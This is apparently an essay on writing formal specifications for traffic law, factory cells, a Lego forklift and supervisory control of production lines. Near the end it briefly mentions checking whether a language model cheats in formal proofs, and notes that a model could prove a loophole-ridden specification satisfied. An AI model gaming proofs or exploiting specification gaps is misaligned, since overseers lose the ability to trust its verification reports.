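Westhofen and colleagues handle open-ended exceptions by writing two formulas for each rule, one for clear compliance and one for clear violations. They treat driving in a convoy and pulling away after waiting in traffic as exceptions to the safe-distance rule. In their simplified example, a vehicle outside a convoy clearly violates the rule if it follows too closely at more than 10 m/s. If it follows too closely at 5 m/s, neither formula holds, and a person has to decide.

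Other rules depend on a driver's judgement. Under Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code, drivers turning at a junction should watch out for pedestrians, give way to those who have started to cross and wait for a "safe gap". Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, quote an earlier translation of part of this rule: □ (watch ∧ cross → give way). On the usual reading of the symbols, a car has to give way only if it is watching, so a car that never watches satisfies the formula. Their English paraphrase makes watching compulsory, which requires different brackets: □ (watch ∧ (cross → give way)). An engineer would still have to decide what counts as watching.

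Schwammberger and Alves add that ordinary temporal logic has no terms for space, which are needed to define a safe gap, so they extend a logic that describes lanes and free road sections. Their model has no pavements, so they represent a pedestrian who wants to cross as a fixed object that blocks the full width of the road.

Rules that depend on what others intend to do raise a different problem, because their formulas refer to the future. On a motorway, a car may not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join from the slip road. Maierhofer and colleagues express "about to join" as ◇ (on the main carriageway), which means that the vehicle is there at some later time. This formula can be checked against a recording after a drive, but it can guide a car on the road only if a prediction replaces the recording. The junction rule for left turns has the same difficulty, because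 it uses another vehicle's later position to determine whether that vehicle is oncoming.

A translation also applies to only one place, because road rules differ between countries and even within them, as Mehdipour and colleagues note. For example, German law requires a zipper merge where a lane ends, with vehicles from the two lanes taking turns. Esterle and colleagues found no such rule in the Vienna Convention, and only some American states have begun to adopt it. Predicates such as "same lane" can be reused abroad, but someone has to check every rule again.

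### How often people break the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| No faster driving on the right | 99.2% |
| No obstruction of traffic | 99.8% |
| All tested rules | 36.6% |

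All vehicles obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and keeping an emergency lane free, but the recordings contained no situations that would have tested these rules. The individual violation rates in the table add up to 65%, and 63% of the vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most about 2% can have broken more than one. A small group of reckless drivers therefore cannot account for these violations.

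Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China for rule violations, assuming a reaction time of 1 s. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. About 1% of vehicles in the German recordings and more than 2% in the Chinese ones broke the zipper rule. Chinese drivers also overtook with too small a speed difference much more often. Esterle and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to differences in the law, in what counts as a significant speed difference, or in traffic.

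The results depend heavily on what the researchers count. Esterle and colleagues measured the share of time that drivers spent too close, whereas Maierhofer and colleagues failed any vehicle that was at the wrong distance for even a moment. Each motorway recording lasts only several seconds, so even fewer drivers would pass over a whole journey.

Violations on this scale could mean that people drive badly or that the formula is wrong. A gap of 11 m at 108 km/h is very short, and following more closely than that is hard to defend. But the formula requires much more distance when the car is faster than the vehicle ahead, such as 48 m for a car at 126 km/h behind a truck at 80 km/h. A driver who starts to pull out 40 m behind that truck breaks the rule, although many people would call this normal overtaking. The published totals don't separate her from a driver who stays 8 m behind someone for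 minutes.

About 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign formula at two German junctions, but most of them never passed a stop sign and so obeyed it automatically. If fewer than half of the vehicles passed the sign, more than a fifth of those broke the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues report that these drivers rolled through slowly or stopped on or just after the line. Rolling through is a violation however "stop" is defined. But the formula also counts stopping for only two seconds, or 1.5 m before the line, as a violation, which is stricter than the sign itself.

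Recordings can at least expose some bad formulas. Esterle and colleagues treat a violation rate close to 100% as a probable sign of an error in the formula, and they corrected several predicates after their own tests. This method is worse at detecting rules that are too lenient. For example, almost all drivers would comply with a safe distance of 1 m, even though that is too short to protect anyone.

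### Searching simulations for violations

Formalised laws can also be used to test driving software. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, translated Chinese traffic regulations into temporal logic and built a program that searches simulated traffic for situations in which a self-driving system breaks them. They could express 57 of 60 relevant rules and test 24. They could not test most of the others because the simulator lacked features such as railway tracks or traffic lights with arrows. One rule they could not express requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff.

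LawBreaker first works out the different ways to break a formula. For example, □ ((a ∨ b) → c) can be broken in two ways, if a happens without c or if b happens without c. LawBreaker then scores each simulated drive by how close the drive came to each violation. If the limit is 80 km/h, a drive with a top speed of 75 km/h scores −5 and one that reaches 85 km/h scores 5. LawBreaker favours the drives with the highest scores, changes details such as the weather or the speeds of other vehicles, and runs the new versions.

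Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and found violations of 14 laws. In one case, the car hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog, or misjudged its distance from a turning bus while overtaking and hit it. It also sometimes circled without ever reaching its destination, which a test for collisions alone would miss. Accidents also occurred in 173 of the test cases, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. The newer version used a learned model and drove more aggressively.

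The guided search found only slightly more kinds of violation than random testing. In 420 drives, it found on average 16 to 25 of 82 possible kinds, depending on the scenario and the software version, while random testing found 15 to 24. Sun and colleagues repeated each problem case at least three times but could not rule out that the simulator caused some of them.

Some of the violations also depend on the translation. Under Article 38 of the regulations, vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green. The formula turns this permission into a duty by requiring the car to start moving within two time steps if the way is clear, so a car that waits longer violates the formula but not the quoted law.

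Two translations of the rule for yellow lights differ widely. LawBreaker's formula requires a car at any speed to stop if the line is up to 3.5 distance units ahead, presumably metres. A car at 50 km/h needs 12 m to stop even when braking at 8 m/s², so if the light changes when the car is 3 m from the line, it can comply only by stopping in the junction. The German formula requires a car to stop only if it can do so by braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, that takes 24 m, so a car closer than that may continue.

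### Language models as translators

Translating rules by hand takes lawyers and engineers a long time, so researchers have turned to large language models. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. TR2MTL prompts the model to reason step by step and keeps a person involved.

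Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tried to do without the person. They gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line, and asked for code in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. Identify who does what, under which conditions, whether the rule forbids, permits or requires it, and what it takes for granted.
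2. Describe the traffic scene that the rule assumes.
3. Translate the result into predicates, if possible from a list of 60.
4. Print the code with a short explanation.

GPT-4.1 translated 75% of the rules correctly. With a simpler prompt and nineteen worked examples, it got 60% right, or 55% when the rules were in a more regular form of English. The simpler prompts were less reliable on implied causes and exceptions, and on whether a rule was a duty, a ban or a permission. The test covered twenty rules, so the gap between 75% and 60% is only three rules. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the test also doesn't show how well newer models would do.

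Errors of this kind can be hard to see in the finished code. One example bans crossing a solid white line to overtake in the oncoming lane. The code applies the ban if the driver and the slower vehicle are both driving in the first lane and the driver uses the second to overtake. If "driving in" refers to the car's current lane, the ban ends once the car is completely in the oncoming lane. The model also listed as a fact that a solid white line separates opposing traffic. Such lines can also separate lanes going in the same direction, although this rule separately checks that the second lane is oncoming.

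Nobody reviews the output before it becomes a rule. If the list has no suitable predicate, the model may invent one, and Zin and colleagues leave checking invented predicates to future work. They propose that a language model look for duplicates and a person approve the rest. The printed explanation should make the person's review easier, much like the prose version Maierhofer and colleagues wrote for lawyers. Hand-made formulas don't always get legal review either. Law researchers in Würzburg supported the work on junction rules, but Esterle and colleagues still had to find legal experts to verify their analysis.

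Some systems use a language model during the drive instead. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes one that retrieves the traffic laws for the current situation and has the model interpret them for the planning software. This makes it easier to adapt to regional rules, but no lawyer can check the model's interpretation before the software uses it.

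In *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a multimodal language model proposes an action, and a set of logical rules tests it before the car acts. Each rule has a weight, so breaking one makes an action less likely instead of impossible. One example rule is "stop sign → stop or decelerate". A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h and drives past the sign satisfies this rule, however high its weight.

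## Writing the requirements of a factory cell and a forklift

Engineers usually have to write a factory's requirements themselves before translating them into logic, whereas traffic law is already written down. A benchmark from the 1990s shows how much they can miss. The research centre FZI in Karlsruhe described a small production cell in ordinary language and invited teams to develop control software for it and prove the software correct. *Formal Development of Reactive Systems* (1995) compares 18 of their approaches. The cell was once well known among researchers in formal methods, and *The Unheralded Value of the Multiway Rendezvous* (2017) used it to illustrate a way of synchronising machines.

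### The production cell

The cell represents a real installation in a Karlsruhe metal-processing plant, as Lindner explains in *Task Description*. Six machines handle each piece of metal in turn:

1. The feed belt carries an unforged blank to a rotary table.
2. The table rises and turns by about 45 degrees, so that the robot can grip the blank at the right height and angle.
3. Arm 1 of the robot picks up the blank with an electromagnet and puts it into the press.
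4. The press forges the blank and opens again.
5. Arm 2 takes out the forged plate and puts it on the deposit belt.
6. A crane carries the plate back to the feed belt.

The crane is there so the model can run without an operator during demonstrations. The model's press doesn't change the metal, so the same plates can be reused indefinitely.

The robot has two arms, so it can fetch a new blank while the press is working on the previous one. The arms are at different heights and cannot move up or down, so the press needs three positions: low for unloading, middle for loading and high for pressing. The control program reads 14 sensors and operates 13 motors and magnets.

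Lindner lists 21 safety rules, which follow from four principles:

- Machines stay within their range. For example, the robot must not turn clockwise when arm 1 already points at the table.
- Machines don't collide. The press may close only when no robot arm is inside it.
- Blanks drop only in safe places. Arm 2 may switch off its magnet only above the deposit belt.
- Blanks stay apart. The robot must not put a blank into the press if there is already one in it.

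Most of these rules are easy to write in temporal logic. One example is □ (press closing → no arm in the press). Lindner warns that breaking a safety rule could injure people, but none of the 21 rules mentions a person and none of the 14 sensors detects one. A controller could obey every rule and still swing the robot into someone reaching into the cell. A real cell would also need a fence or the separation distance between robots and workers.

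The liveness requirement is that every blank that enters on the feed belt eventually returns there, forged. Burghardt (2014), in *Experiences in Developing Time-Critical Systems*, a paper he wrote in 1994, stops one machine earlier. For every blank x, his version amounts to

□ (x is unforged on the feed belt → ◇ x is forged on the deposit belt).

Lindner called his list a "pool of ideas" and let the teams choose what to prove. Most proved only weaker forms of liveness, according to Börger and Mearelli's *Integrating ASMs into the Software Development Life Cycle* (1997). One team, Fuchs and Philipps, showed that every part that enters the factory leaves it again. The table compares three requirements. Its second column gives behaviour that the wording permits, not what any team's controller did.

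| Liveness requirement | Behaviour that also satisfies it |
|---|---|
| At every moment, at least one machine is running | A belt runs forever with nothing on it |
| Every part that enters the cell leaves it again | Every part leaves unforged |
| Every unforged blank on the feed belt is later forged on the deposit belt | No blank ever reaches the feed belt |

### What the teams found missing

Burghardt noticed that the safety rules he had received did not stop the feed belt from delivering a blank to a table that already held one. Lindner's published list includes a rule against this. Burghardt attributes the risk of such omissions to listing dangerous situations one by one. The alternative was a single rule that no two machines may collide, but proving it would have required the exact shape and path of every machine and a separate proof for each pair, however far apart they were. He counted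 n·(n − 1) proofs for n machines, or 30 for six. He decided that this was too much work and kept the list.

The first versions also lacked a sensor at the end of the feed belt. The German task description in Burghardt (1996), *Formale Entwicklung einer Steuerung für eine Fertigungszelle mit SYSYFOS*, has 13 sensors, none of them in that position. Schellhorn (1994), in *Specification and Verification of Distributed Technical Systems with Central Control*, had to assume one there because the program could not otherwise detect when a blank had moved onto the table. It became the fourteenth sensor in Lindner's list.

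Börger and Mearelli point out other gaps that remained in the later text, which gives no speeds or sizes and no signal that the press has finished forging. They had to assume, among other things, that each belt has room for two pieces and that every moving piece eventually arrives. One rule also fails for the first blank if the program follows it literally. It allows a new blank onto the feed belt only if the sensor confirms that the previous one has reached the end, which cannot happen before the first blank. Börger and Mearelli avoid this by marking the belt as free at the start.

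The description also suggests an order for the robot's work: take a blank from the table, take a forged plate from the press, put the plate on the deposit belt, then load the press. Schellhorn found that if the cell contains only one piece of metal, a robot that follows this order exactly picks up the piece and then waits forever at the empty press. Börger and Mearelli keep the order but start with a blank already in the press. When no more blanks arrive, the final one stays in the press because the robot is waiting at the table for another. They call this the last piece problem, which another team had discovered with an automatic checker.

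The proof that every blank gets forged and delivered therefore assumes that another blank always follows. In a factory that works in batches, this assumption would fail at the end of every batch. Letting the robot choose its next action solves the problem and raises the number of blanks the cell can process at once from seven to eight.

The crane, which FZI had added for demonstrations, made the specification harder to write. It sends the plates round in a circle, so the cell as a whole produces nothing. Burghardt therefore could not find a goal for the whole loop that ruled out a cell with no machines. He solved this by pretending that the crane turns forged plates back into unforged blanks, and then wrote one goal for the crane and another for the rest of the cell. The table above shows the second goal.

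Some assumptions were so obvious that nobody had thought to write them down. One of Burghardt's rules lets arm 1 enter the press only when the press is in its middle position. If the press is anywhere else, his controller stops the arm at a certain distance from it. This is safe only if the arm has to pass through every point on its way into the press. Real arms do, but his formulas didn't include this condition, and he noticed only when his proofs failed. He then had to add a form of the intermediate value theorem from calculus for every movement that needed it.

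Schellhorn found about 30 errors in the same way. Some were typing errors and some were mistakes in the robot's strategy, but most were missing conditions in his formal description of the states the cell should stay in. These errors made a proof fail, but a proof that every part leaves the cell can succeed even if the parts have not been forged.

### A forklift built from its specification

The cell's teams mostly designed a controller first and then tried to prove it correct. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, wrote only the specification and had a tool generate the controller, which they then ran on a Lego robot. The robot has two motors for driving and one for lifting. Its sensors detect stations, obstacles and cargo, and it has an emergency button. They started with six requirements:

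1. Do not run into obstacles.
2. Pick up and drop cargo only at stations.
3. Do not try to lift cargo when already carrying some.
4. Always keep delivering cargo.
5. Never drop cargo at the station where it came from.
6. Stop if someone presses the emergency button.

GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted part of temporal logic. A GR(1) specification combines assumptions and guarantees in the usual if-then form. Both sides can contain conditions on the start, rules about the current and next step, and goals that must come true again and again, written □◇. For the goals, the form is

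(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ),

where the a's are what the environment must keep doing and the g's are what the controller must keep achieving. The restriction makes synthesis much faster. For full temporal logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For GR(1), it grows in proportion to m·n·N², where N is the number of possible states.

Maoz and Ringert made two variants. The first pauses for two seconds after every step so the robot can finish turning or lifting before it reads its sensors again. The second runs continuously and adds a signal that confirms when the lift motor has finished.

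| | With pauses | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | at least 2 s | about 0.05 s |
| Assumptions | 7 | 9 |
| Guarantees | 12 | 14 |
| Synthesis time | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| States in the controller | 3,412 | 2,888 |

The two-second pause is an assumption that the first variant's formulas leave out. When Maoz and Ringert ran that controller without the pause, the forklift drove over cargo that it should already have lifted. It also started to drop cargo at a station but drove off before the fork was down, then tried to get away from the falling cargo as if it were an obstacle.

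The fourth requirement, to keep delivering, became □◇ (drop cargo ∨ emergency button ∨ low obstacle). The last two alternatives excuse the forklift when it cannot deliver. But if a low obstacle keeps appearing every few minutes, the forklift satisfies the formula without delivering anything, even if it has plenty of time to deliver between obstacles.

### Assumptions that failed on the floor

An early version assumed that turning always clears the view in the next step: □ (turning → X clear). The generated controller looked fine on inspection, but on the floor the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped. Changing "next" to "eventually" fixed this, but the forklift then turned once and waited for the obstacle to disappear, since the assumption now guaranteed that it would. The final version guarantees a clear view only if the forklift keeps turning or reversing.

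In the continuous variant, unreliable sensors had more serious effects. Once, the forklift wrongly detected a station and stopped to drop its cargo, but the next reading showed no station. This broke the assumption that the station signal doesn't change while the forklift stands still, and the forklift never moved again.

Another assumption allowed at most two low obstacles between stations. When an object was right at the limit of the distance sensor's range, the reading flickered and the controller counted more than two. From then on, the forklift drove forward without stopping at obstacles. The rule against hitting obstacles was the most important safety rule in the specification, but the controller had to obey it only while the assumptions held, and the miscount had violated one of them.

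### How a controller can make an assumption false

In these cases, the world broke the assumption. A controller can also do it. In an early version of the first variant, the forklift sometimes stopped for no visible reason and stayed there. The specification contained two assumptions about the station signal:

- □ (stopped → the signal stays the same in the next step).
- □ (driving forward → ◇ the signal is off).

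Each is reasonable on its own. A forklift that isn't moving cannot leave a station, and one that drives forward will leave it sooner or later. The controller combined them as follows:

1. The forklift is at a station and drives forward. The second assumption now requires the signal to go off at some point.
2. If the signal is still on in the next step, the forklift stops for good.
3. Because the forklift is standing still, the first assumption requires the signal to stay on.

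The environment cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the "if" part of the specification is false and the whole implication is true even if the forklift never delivers. The synthesis algorithm accepts this outcome because it searches for any way to make the implication true.

Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having the tool label each of the controller's moves with its purpose: reaching a goal, working towards one or blocking one of the environment's goals. This worked because the controller had only 80 states. They then rewrote the second assumption. One wording that removes the loophole is □ (driving forward → ◇ (the signal is off ∨ not driving forward)). This assumption stays true if the forklift stops, so the forklift still has to deliver.

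### Checks for faulty specifications

The most basic check is realisability, which tests whether any controller could satisfy the specification. The tool treats this as a game in which the environment chooses the sensor readings and the controller chooses the actions. If the environment can always win, the specification is unrealisable, and the tool can return the environment's winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, as an explanation.

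The forklift's specification became unrealisable many times, often because a rule lacked an exception. One version allowed the forklift to leave a station only with cargo, although there might be none to pick up. Maoz and Ringert wanted to assume that every station has cargo within reach, but this was too complicated to express in GR(1). They gave up part of their original intention and let the forklift leave empty.

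In another case, the counterstrategy had 3,735 states. The program for exploring it was too large to compile, so Maoz and Ringert followed it by hand through long chains of similar states. They found that the lift motor could confirm the same lift twice. The first signal recorded the cargo as loaded, and the second recorded it as unloaded. Adding one condition to an assumption fixed this.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe tools that give shorter explanations, such as a small set of requirements that can't all be satisfied together. Other tools use the counterstrategy to propose a new assumption that would make the specification realisable. This is convenient but risky, because the tool can show that the assumption would help but can't check whether it is true. For the loading robot that may move only in a clear area, the assumption □◇ clear would make the task possible, but people don't have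 to keep to it.

Checking for well-separation can reveal the kind of loophole that the forklift used. Maoz and Ringert take the term from Klein and Pnueli, who call an environment well-separated if the system cannot force it to break its assumptions. The test replaces all the guarantees with an impossible goal. If a controller can still win from some situation, it must do so by making an assumption false. The forklift is in such a situation when it has driven forward and is still at the station. Maoz and Ringert had to find this loophole by hand, but their later controllers were too large to inspect, so they wanted a tool to find such loopholes automatically.

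A vacuity check looks for requirements that hold only because the situation they cover never arises. A car that never meets a stop sign, for example, obeys every stop-sign rule. Likewise, the formula □ (p → ◇q) is true if p never happens. The check replaces q with "false" and tests the formula again. For the production cell, q would be "x is forged on the deposit belt". If the controller still passes, no unforged blank ever reached the feed belt, and the original proof gave no evidence that the cell can forge anything.

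All of these checks compare formulas with other formulas, so the assumption about turning in a corner could pass every one of them. Assuming that turning always clears the view is logically consistent, even though it was false for the forklift. For unreliable sensors, Maoz and Ringert point to a method by Ehlers and Topcu for building controllers that tolerate a fixed number of broken assumptions.

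### When software writes the proofs

Much factory machinery runs on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that engineers program in specialised low-level languages. In *Structural Synthesis for GXW Specifications*, Cheng, Hamza and Ruess (2016) generated such programs from temporal logic. They expressed more than 70 control tasks, mainly from industrial training material, using six patterns of formula. A typical pattern is "after this event, keep the motor on until that signal". Such patterns would also suit a language model, which would only need to choose one and fill in the signals, although a specification that fits the patterns can still be incomplete.

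One example is an automatic sliding door specified with seven formulas. When someone enters the sensor's field, the door opens all the way. Once it is fully open, a timer starts. When the timer runs out, the door must keep closing until it is shut, it starts to open again, or someone is in the field.

If a second person is in the field when the timer runs out, the duty to close ends immediately. The timer restarts only when the door becomes fully open, and it already is. After that person leaves, the formulas allow the door to stay open forever, even if more people come and go. All the safety rules still hold, including the one that the door never closes on anyone. A language model could therefore write a program that leaves the door open indefinitely and prove that it satisfies all seven formulas.

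In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that a model's mistakes in a proof do little harm because a small, verified program checks every step.

Such a proof still needs a requirement to prove. Some requirements, such as not crashing with a memory error, are much the same for every program, so engineers can reuse them. But the production cell's main requirements are specific to the cell. Someone has to specify that blanks must come out forged, including the last one, and anticipate that a person might reach in.

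Writing the specification was already the limiting step for machines like the forklift in 2016. The tool took two seconds to generate a controller that was guaranteed to satisfy its specification, but Maoz and Ringert still went through seven versions of the first variant. The hardest problems they report concern assumptions and unrealisable requirements.

Faster proofs would still improve specifications, because failed proofs expose missing conditions. Schellhorn's safety proof had 51 cases that took about a day each, and he completed only 11. A language model that could finish the other 40 overnight might have found more errors. It could also repeat the whole proof after every change to the requirements. But it would not find a gap like the one in the sliding door, because the proof succeeds despite the gap.

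Succinct ran into a related problem when it used Claude Opus to verify the mathematics behind its system VEIL. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the work took one to two times as long as writing the original paper and found a real bug. The company never caught the model cheating in a proof, but a mistake in the trusted base, the part assumed correct without proof, had made one theorem weaker than the claim in the paper. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the work easier for people to review.

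## Coordinating several machines on one production line

The forklift's controller chose every move of one machine. A production line usually has several machines that already run their own programs, and the engineer has to keep them from interfering with each other. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, adds a supervisor, a program that monitors the machines and sometimes prevents one from starting. Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that control engineers did not welcome the theory. It relies on finite automata, which are simple diagrams of states and the steps between them, and an anonymous reviewer wrote that these "have no place in control engineering".

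### A supervisor that only forbids

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, by Ramadge and Wonham, describes a plant (the machines before anyone controls them) by its states and events. An event is instantaneous, such as a machine starting or finishing a job. A supervisor can prevent controllable events, which normally include starts, but not uncontrollable ones such as breakdowns. After each event, the supervisor updates the list of controllable events that may happen next, but it doesn't make any of them happen.

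The specification is a set K of acceptable sequences of events. A supervisor can enforce exactly this set only if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

L contains all the sequences that the plant can produce, Σᵤ contains the uncontrollable events, and K̄ contains the sequences in K together with all their beginnings. In words, if everything has been acceptable so far and an uncontrollable event can come next, the result must still be acceptable. The rule "the buffer never overflows" fails this test because it lets a machine start while the buffer is full, and nothing can then stop the machine from finishing and overflowing the buffer.

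The supervisor then has to be stricter than the specification. It could forbid every start, but then the line would make nothing. Ramadge and Wonham prove that K always has one largest part that passes the test, because combining any two parts that pass gives another part that passes. The supervisor that enforces this largest part forbids as little as possible and leaves every acceptable choice open, whereas the GR(1) tool for the forklift returned one controller out of many.

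The designer also selects marker states, which Cai (2024) describes in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* as "considered as good or desired", such as those in which a task is complete. A supervisor is nonblocking if the plant can reach a marker state from every state the supervisor allows. This is weaker than a liveness requirement, because the plant must always be able to finish but may run forever without finishing.

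### How the transfer line gets stuck

Queen's University's *IDES3 tutorial* describes a standard exercise in the theory, the transfer line. Machine 1 takes parts from an input bin and puts them into buffer 1, which has three slots. Machine 2 takes parts from buffer 1 and puts them into buffer 2, which has one slot. A test unit takes parts from buffer 2, sends the good ones to the output and returns rejects to buffer 1 for machine 2 to process again. The supervisor controls when each of the three starts. Once one of them has taken a part, it does the rest automatically.

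The specification says that neither buffer may overflow and that no machine may take a part from an empty buffer. Let b₁ and b₂ be the numbers of parts in the buffers. Let m₁, m₂ and t be 1 while machine 1, machine 2 and the test unit are working, and 0 while they are idle. Nothing can stop a job once it has started, so every job needs a reserved slot for its part. This gives one rule for each buffer:

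- b₁ + m₁ + t ≤ 3. Machine 1 and the test unit may both deliver to buffer 1.
- b₂ + m₂ ≤ 1. Only machine 2 delivers to buffer 2.

Now follow four parts, A to D, through the line.

| Event | Buffer 1 | Buffer 2 | Test unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reaches the test unit | empty | empty | A |
| B reaches buffer 2 | empty | B | A |
| C and D reach buffer 1 | C, D | B | A |
| The test unit rejects A | C, D, A | B | empty |

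Every row satisfies both rules, but after the last row no machine may start. Machine 1 may not start because buffer 1 is full. Machine 2 may not start because it might finish its part while B is still in buffer 2. The test unit may not take B because, if it rejected B, there would be no slot to return it to. The line stands still until someone removes a part by hand. If the test unit had accepted A, production would have continued, so a line with these rules could run for weeks before a badly timed rejection stopped it.

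Each rule works on its own. The rule for buffer 1 would never stop the line if buffer 2 had unlimited space, and the rule for buffer 2 would never stop it if buffer 1 had unlimited space. Ramadge and Wonham warn that two nonblocking supervisors can block when they run together, and Wonham and colleagues call such local supervisors "myopic".

### The limit on parts in the loop

The stuck line contains four parts. To see that four is always too many, let n be the number of parts in the loop, including any part on machine 1, which will enter buffer 1 whatever the supervisor does:

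n = m₁ + b₁ + m₂ + b₂ + t.

Adding the two buffer rules gives n ≤ 4. If n = 4, both sums are at their limits. Starting machine 1 or the test unit would raise the first sum to 4, and starting machine 2 would raise the second to 2. The line would stay blocked unless a part already under test was accepted, which the supervisor can't guarantee.

If n = 3, there are two cases. Either the second sum is 1 and the first is 2, so the test unit can take the part from buffer 2 once it is there and the unit is free. Or the second sum is 0, and machine 2 can take a part as soon as there is one in buffer 1. The line can always move on, so the limit is

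n ≤ 3 + 1 − 1 = 3.

For buffers with c₁ and c₂ slots in the same layout, the limit is c₁ + c₂ − 1.

A synthesis tool can find this by elimination. The machines and buffers have 2·4·2·2·2 = 64 combinations of states, and the two buffer rules allow 36 of them. Four of the 36 have four parts in the loop and none under test, so they lead to a standstill. Another four have four parts in the loop, one of them under test. A reject would turn each of these into one of the first four, so the tool removes them too. That leaves 28, the number of states in Queen's University's solution.

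The machines then need only two restrictions besides not taking parts from empty buffers. Machine 1 may start only if the loop contains at most two parts, and machine 2 may start only if buffer 2 is empty.

The result depends on the choice of marker states. If only an empty line counts as finished, the tool returns a supervisor with 28 states. A designer might instead mark every state in which all machines are idle, whatever the buffers contain, because that is how the line looks at the end of a shift. But the machines are also idle when the line is stuck, so the tool would treat the standstill as a finished task and return a supervisor with all 36 states.

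Even the 28-state supervisor relies on the assumption that every part can eventually pass the test. Suppose three parts have a defect that machine 2 cannot repair. They go round the loop forever, and machine 1 can never start again because the loop is at its limit. Machine 2 and the test unit keep working, but the line produces nothing. The supervisor is still nonblocking, because in the model any test could end in acceptance. A real line needs another rule, such as scrapping a part after its third reject.

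### Wafers inside a lithography machine

The transfer line is small enough to check by hand, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combinations.

The Dutch company ASML builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Each machine contains a small production line that brings wafers in, prepares them and takes them out. Deadlock is a practical concern on this line. In *Model Checker Aided Design of a Controller for a Wafer Scanner* (2006), Hendriks, van den Nieuwelaar and Vaandrager used model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model, to compute a policy for avoiding deadlock. An ASML patent application refers to their paper.

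Van der Sanden, Reniers and Geilen (2015) designed a supervisor to control how wafers move through a machine. They modelled the uncontrolled machine and the requirements separately, using many small automata with variables. A variable lets an engineer describe a 50-slot buffer with one counter instead of 51 states. An event shared by several automata happens only when all of them allow it, so an engineer can add a requirement as another automaton without changing the others. On the transfer line, the loop limit could be an automaton that counts up when machine 1 starts and down when the test unit accepts a part.

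Van der Sanden and colleagues report that this made the model easier to adapt and its requirements easier to trace. But a single supervisor for the whole system was too large to compute, so they generated local supervisors that keep parts of it safe. As the transfer line shows, local supervisors can each be correct and still together bring the wafers to a standstill, so someone has to check for that separately.

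Synthesis tools are still developing. Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues (2025) describe and test one in *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0*. These tools let engineers spend most of their time writing requirements and checking them in simulation.

### Adding throughput

A supervisor that only forbids actions does not require the line to run fast. Suppose machine 1 needs 30 seconds per part, machine 2 needs 40 and the test unit needs 20, with no rejects and no time lost between machines. The supervisor lets the line handle one part at a time, in which case each part takes 90 seconds and the line makes 40 an hour. If every machine instead starts as soon as the supervisor allows, machine 2 never has to wait and the line makes 90 an hour.

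To choose between them, engineers add a duration to each action and look for the fastest sequence that the supervisor allows. The same calculation shows which machine is worth improving. Halving machine 1's time to 15 seconds would not raise output, because machine 2 would still take 40 seconds. Cutting machine 2's time to 30 seconds would raise output to 120 an hour.

Van der Sanden later wrote a thesis on this subject, *Performance analysis and optimization of supervisory controllers* (2018). *The system conductor*, an article from TNO-ESI, a Dutch research institute for high-tech equipment, reports that ASML's developers used a tool called LSAT to evaluate how changes to the wafer handler's mechanics and supervisor would affect performance. TNO-ESI adds that an LSAT model can also serve as the specification, which is otherwise often a Word file that nobody can execute. The institute is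 now combining LSAT with AI. *Van model naar machine*, a 2026 FHI article on this work, says the aim is better design decisions rather than the cleverest algorithms.

This approach searches for a faster sequence only among those the supervisor permits, so it can't accept a collision in exchange for more wafers. But if the rules fail to forbid a harmful sequence, the search can still choose it. Parts per hour is also only one possible target, and a factory with urgent orders would need a different one.

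### Giving each machine its own rules

A central supervisor has to exchange signals with every machine, and if it fails, the whole line stops. In *Supervisor localization for large discrete-event systems*, Cai and Wonham (2010) avoid this by dividing the supervisor into local controllers, one set for each machine. They demonstrated the method on the Karlsruhe production cell. The division is simple for the transfer line.

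| Machine | May start if | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | fewer than three of its parts are still waiting for acceptance | a message for each accepted part |
| Machine 2 | buffer 1 has a part and buffer 2 is empty | the contents of both buffers |
| Test unit | buffer 2 has a part | the contents of buffer 2 |

Together, these rules permit exactly what the central supervisor permits. None mentions deadlock, and an engineer who saw only machine 1's program could not tell why the limit is three. If the factory later reduces buffer 1 to two slots, someone has to remember to change the limit to two, even though machine 1 has not changed.

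The count is also correct only if every part that leaves the loop has been accepted by the test unit. If a worker removes a defective part by hand, machine 1 receives no message and keeps counting it. After three such removals, machine 1 never starts again. Lost messages have the same effect.

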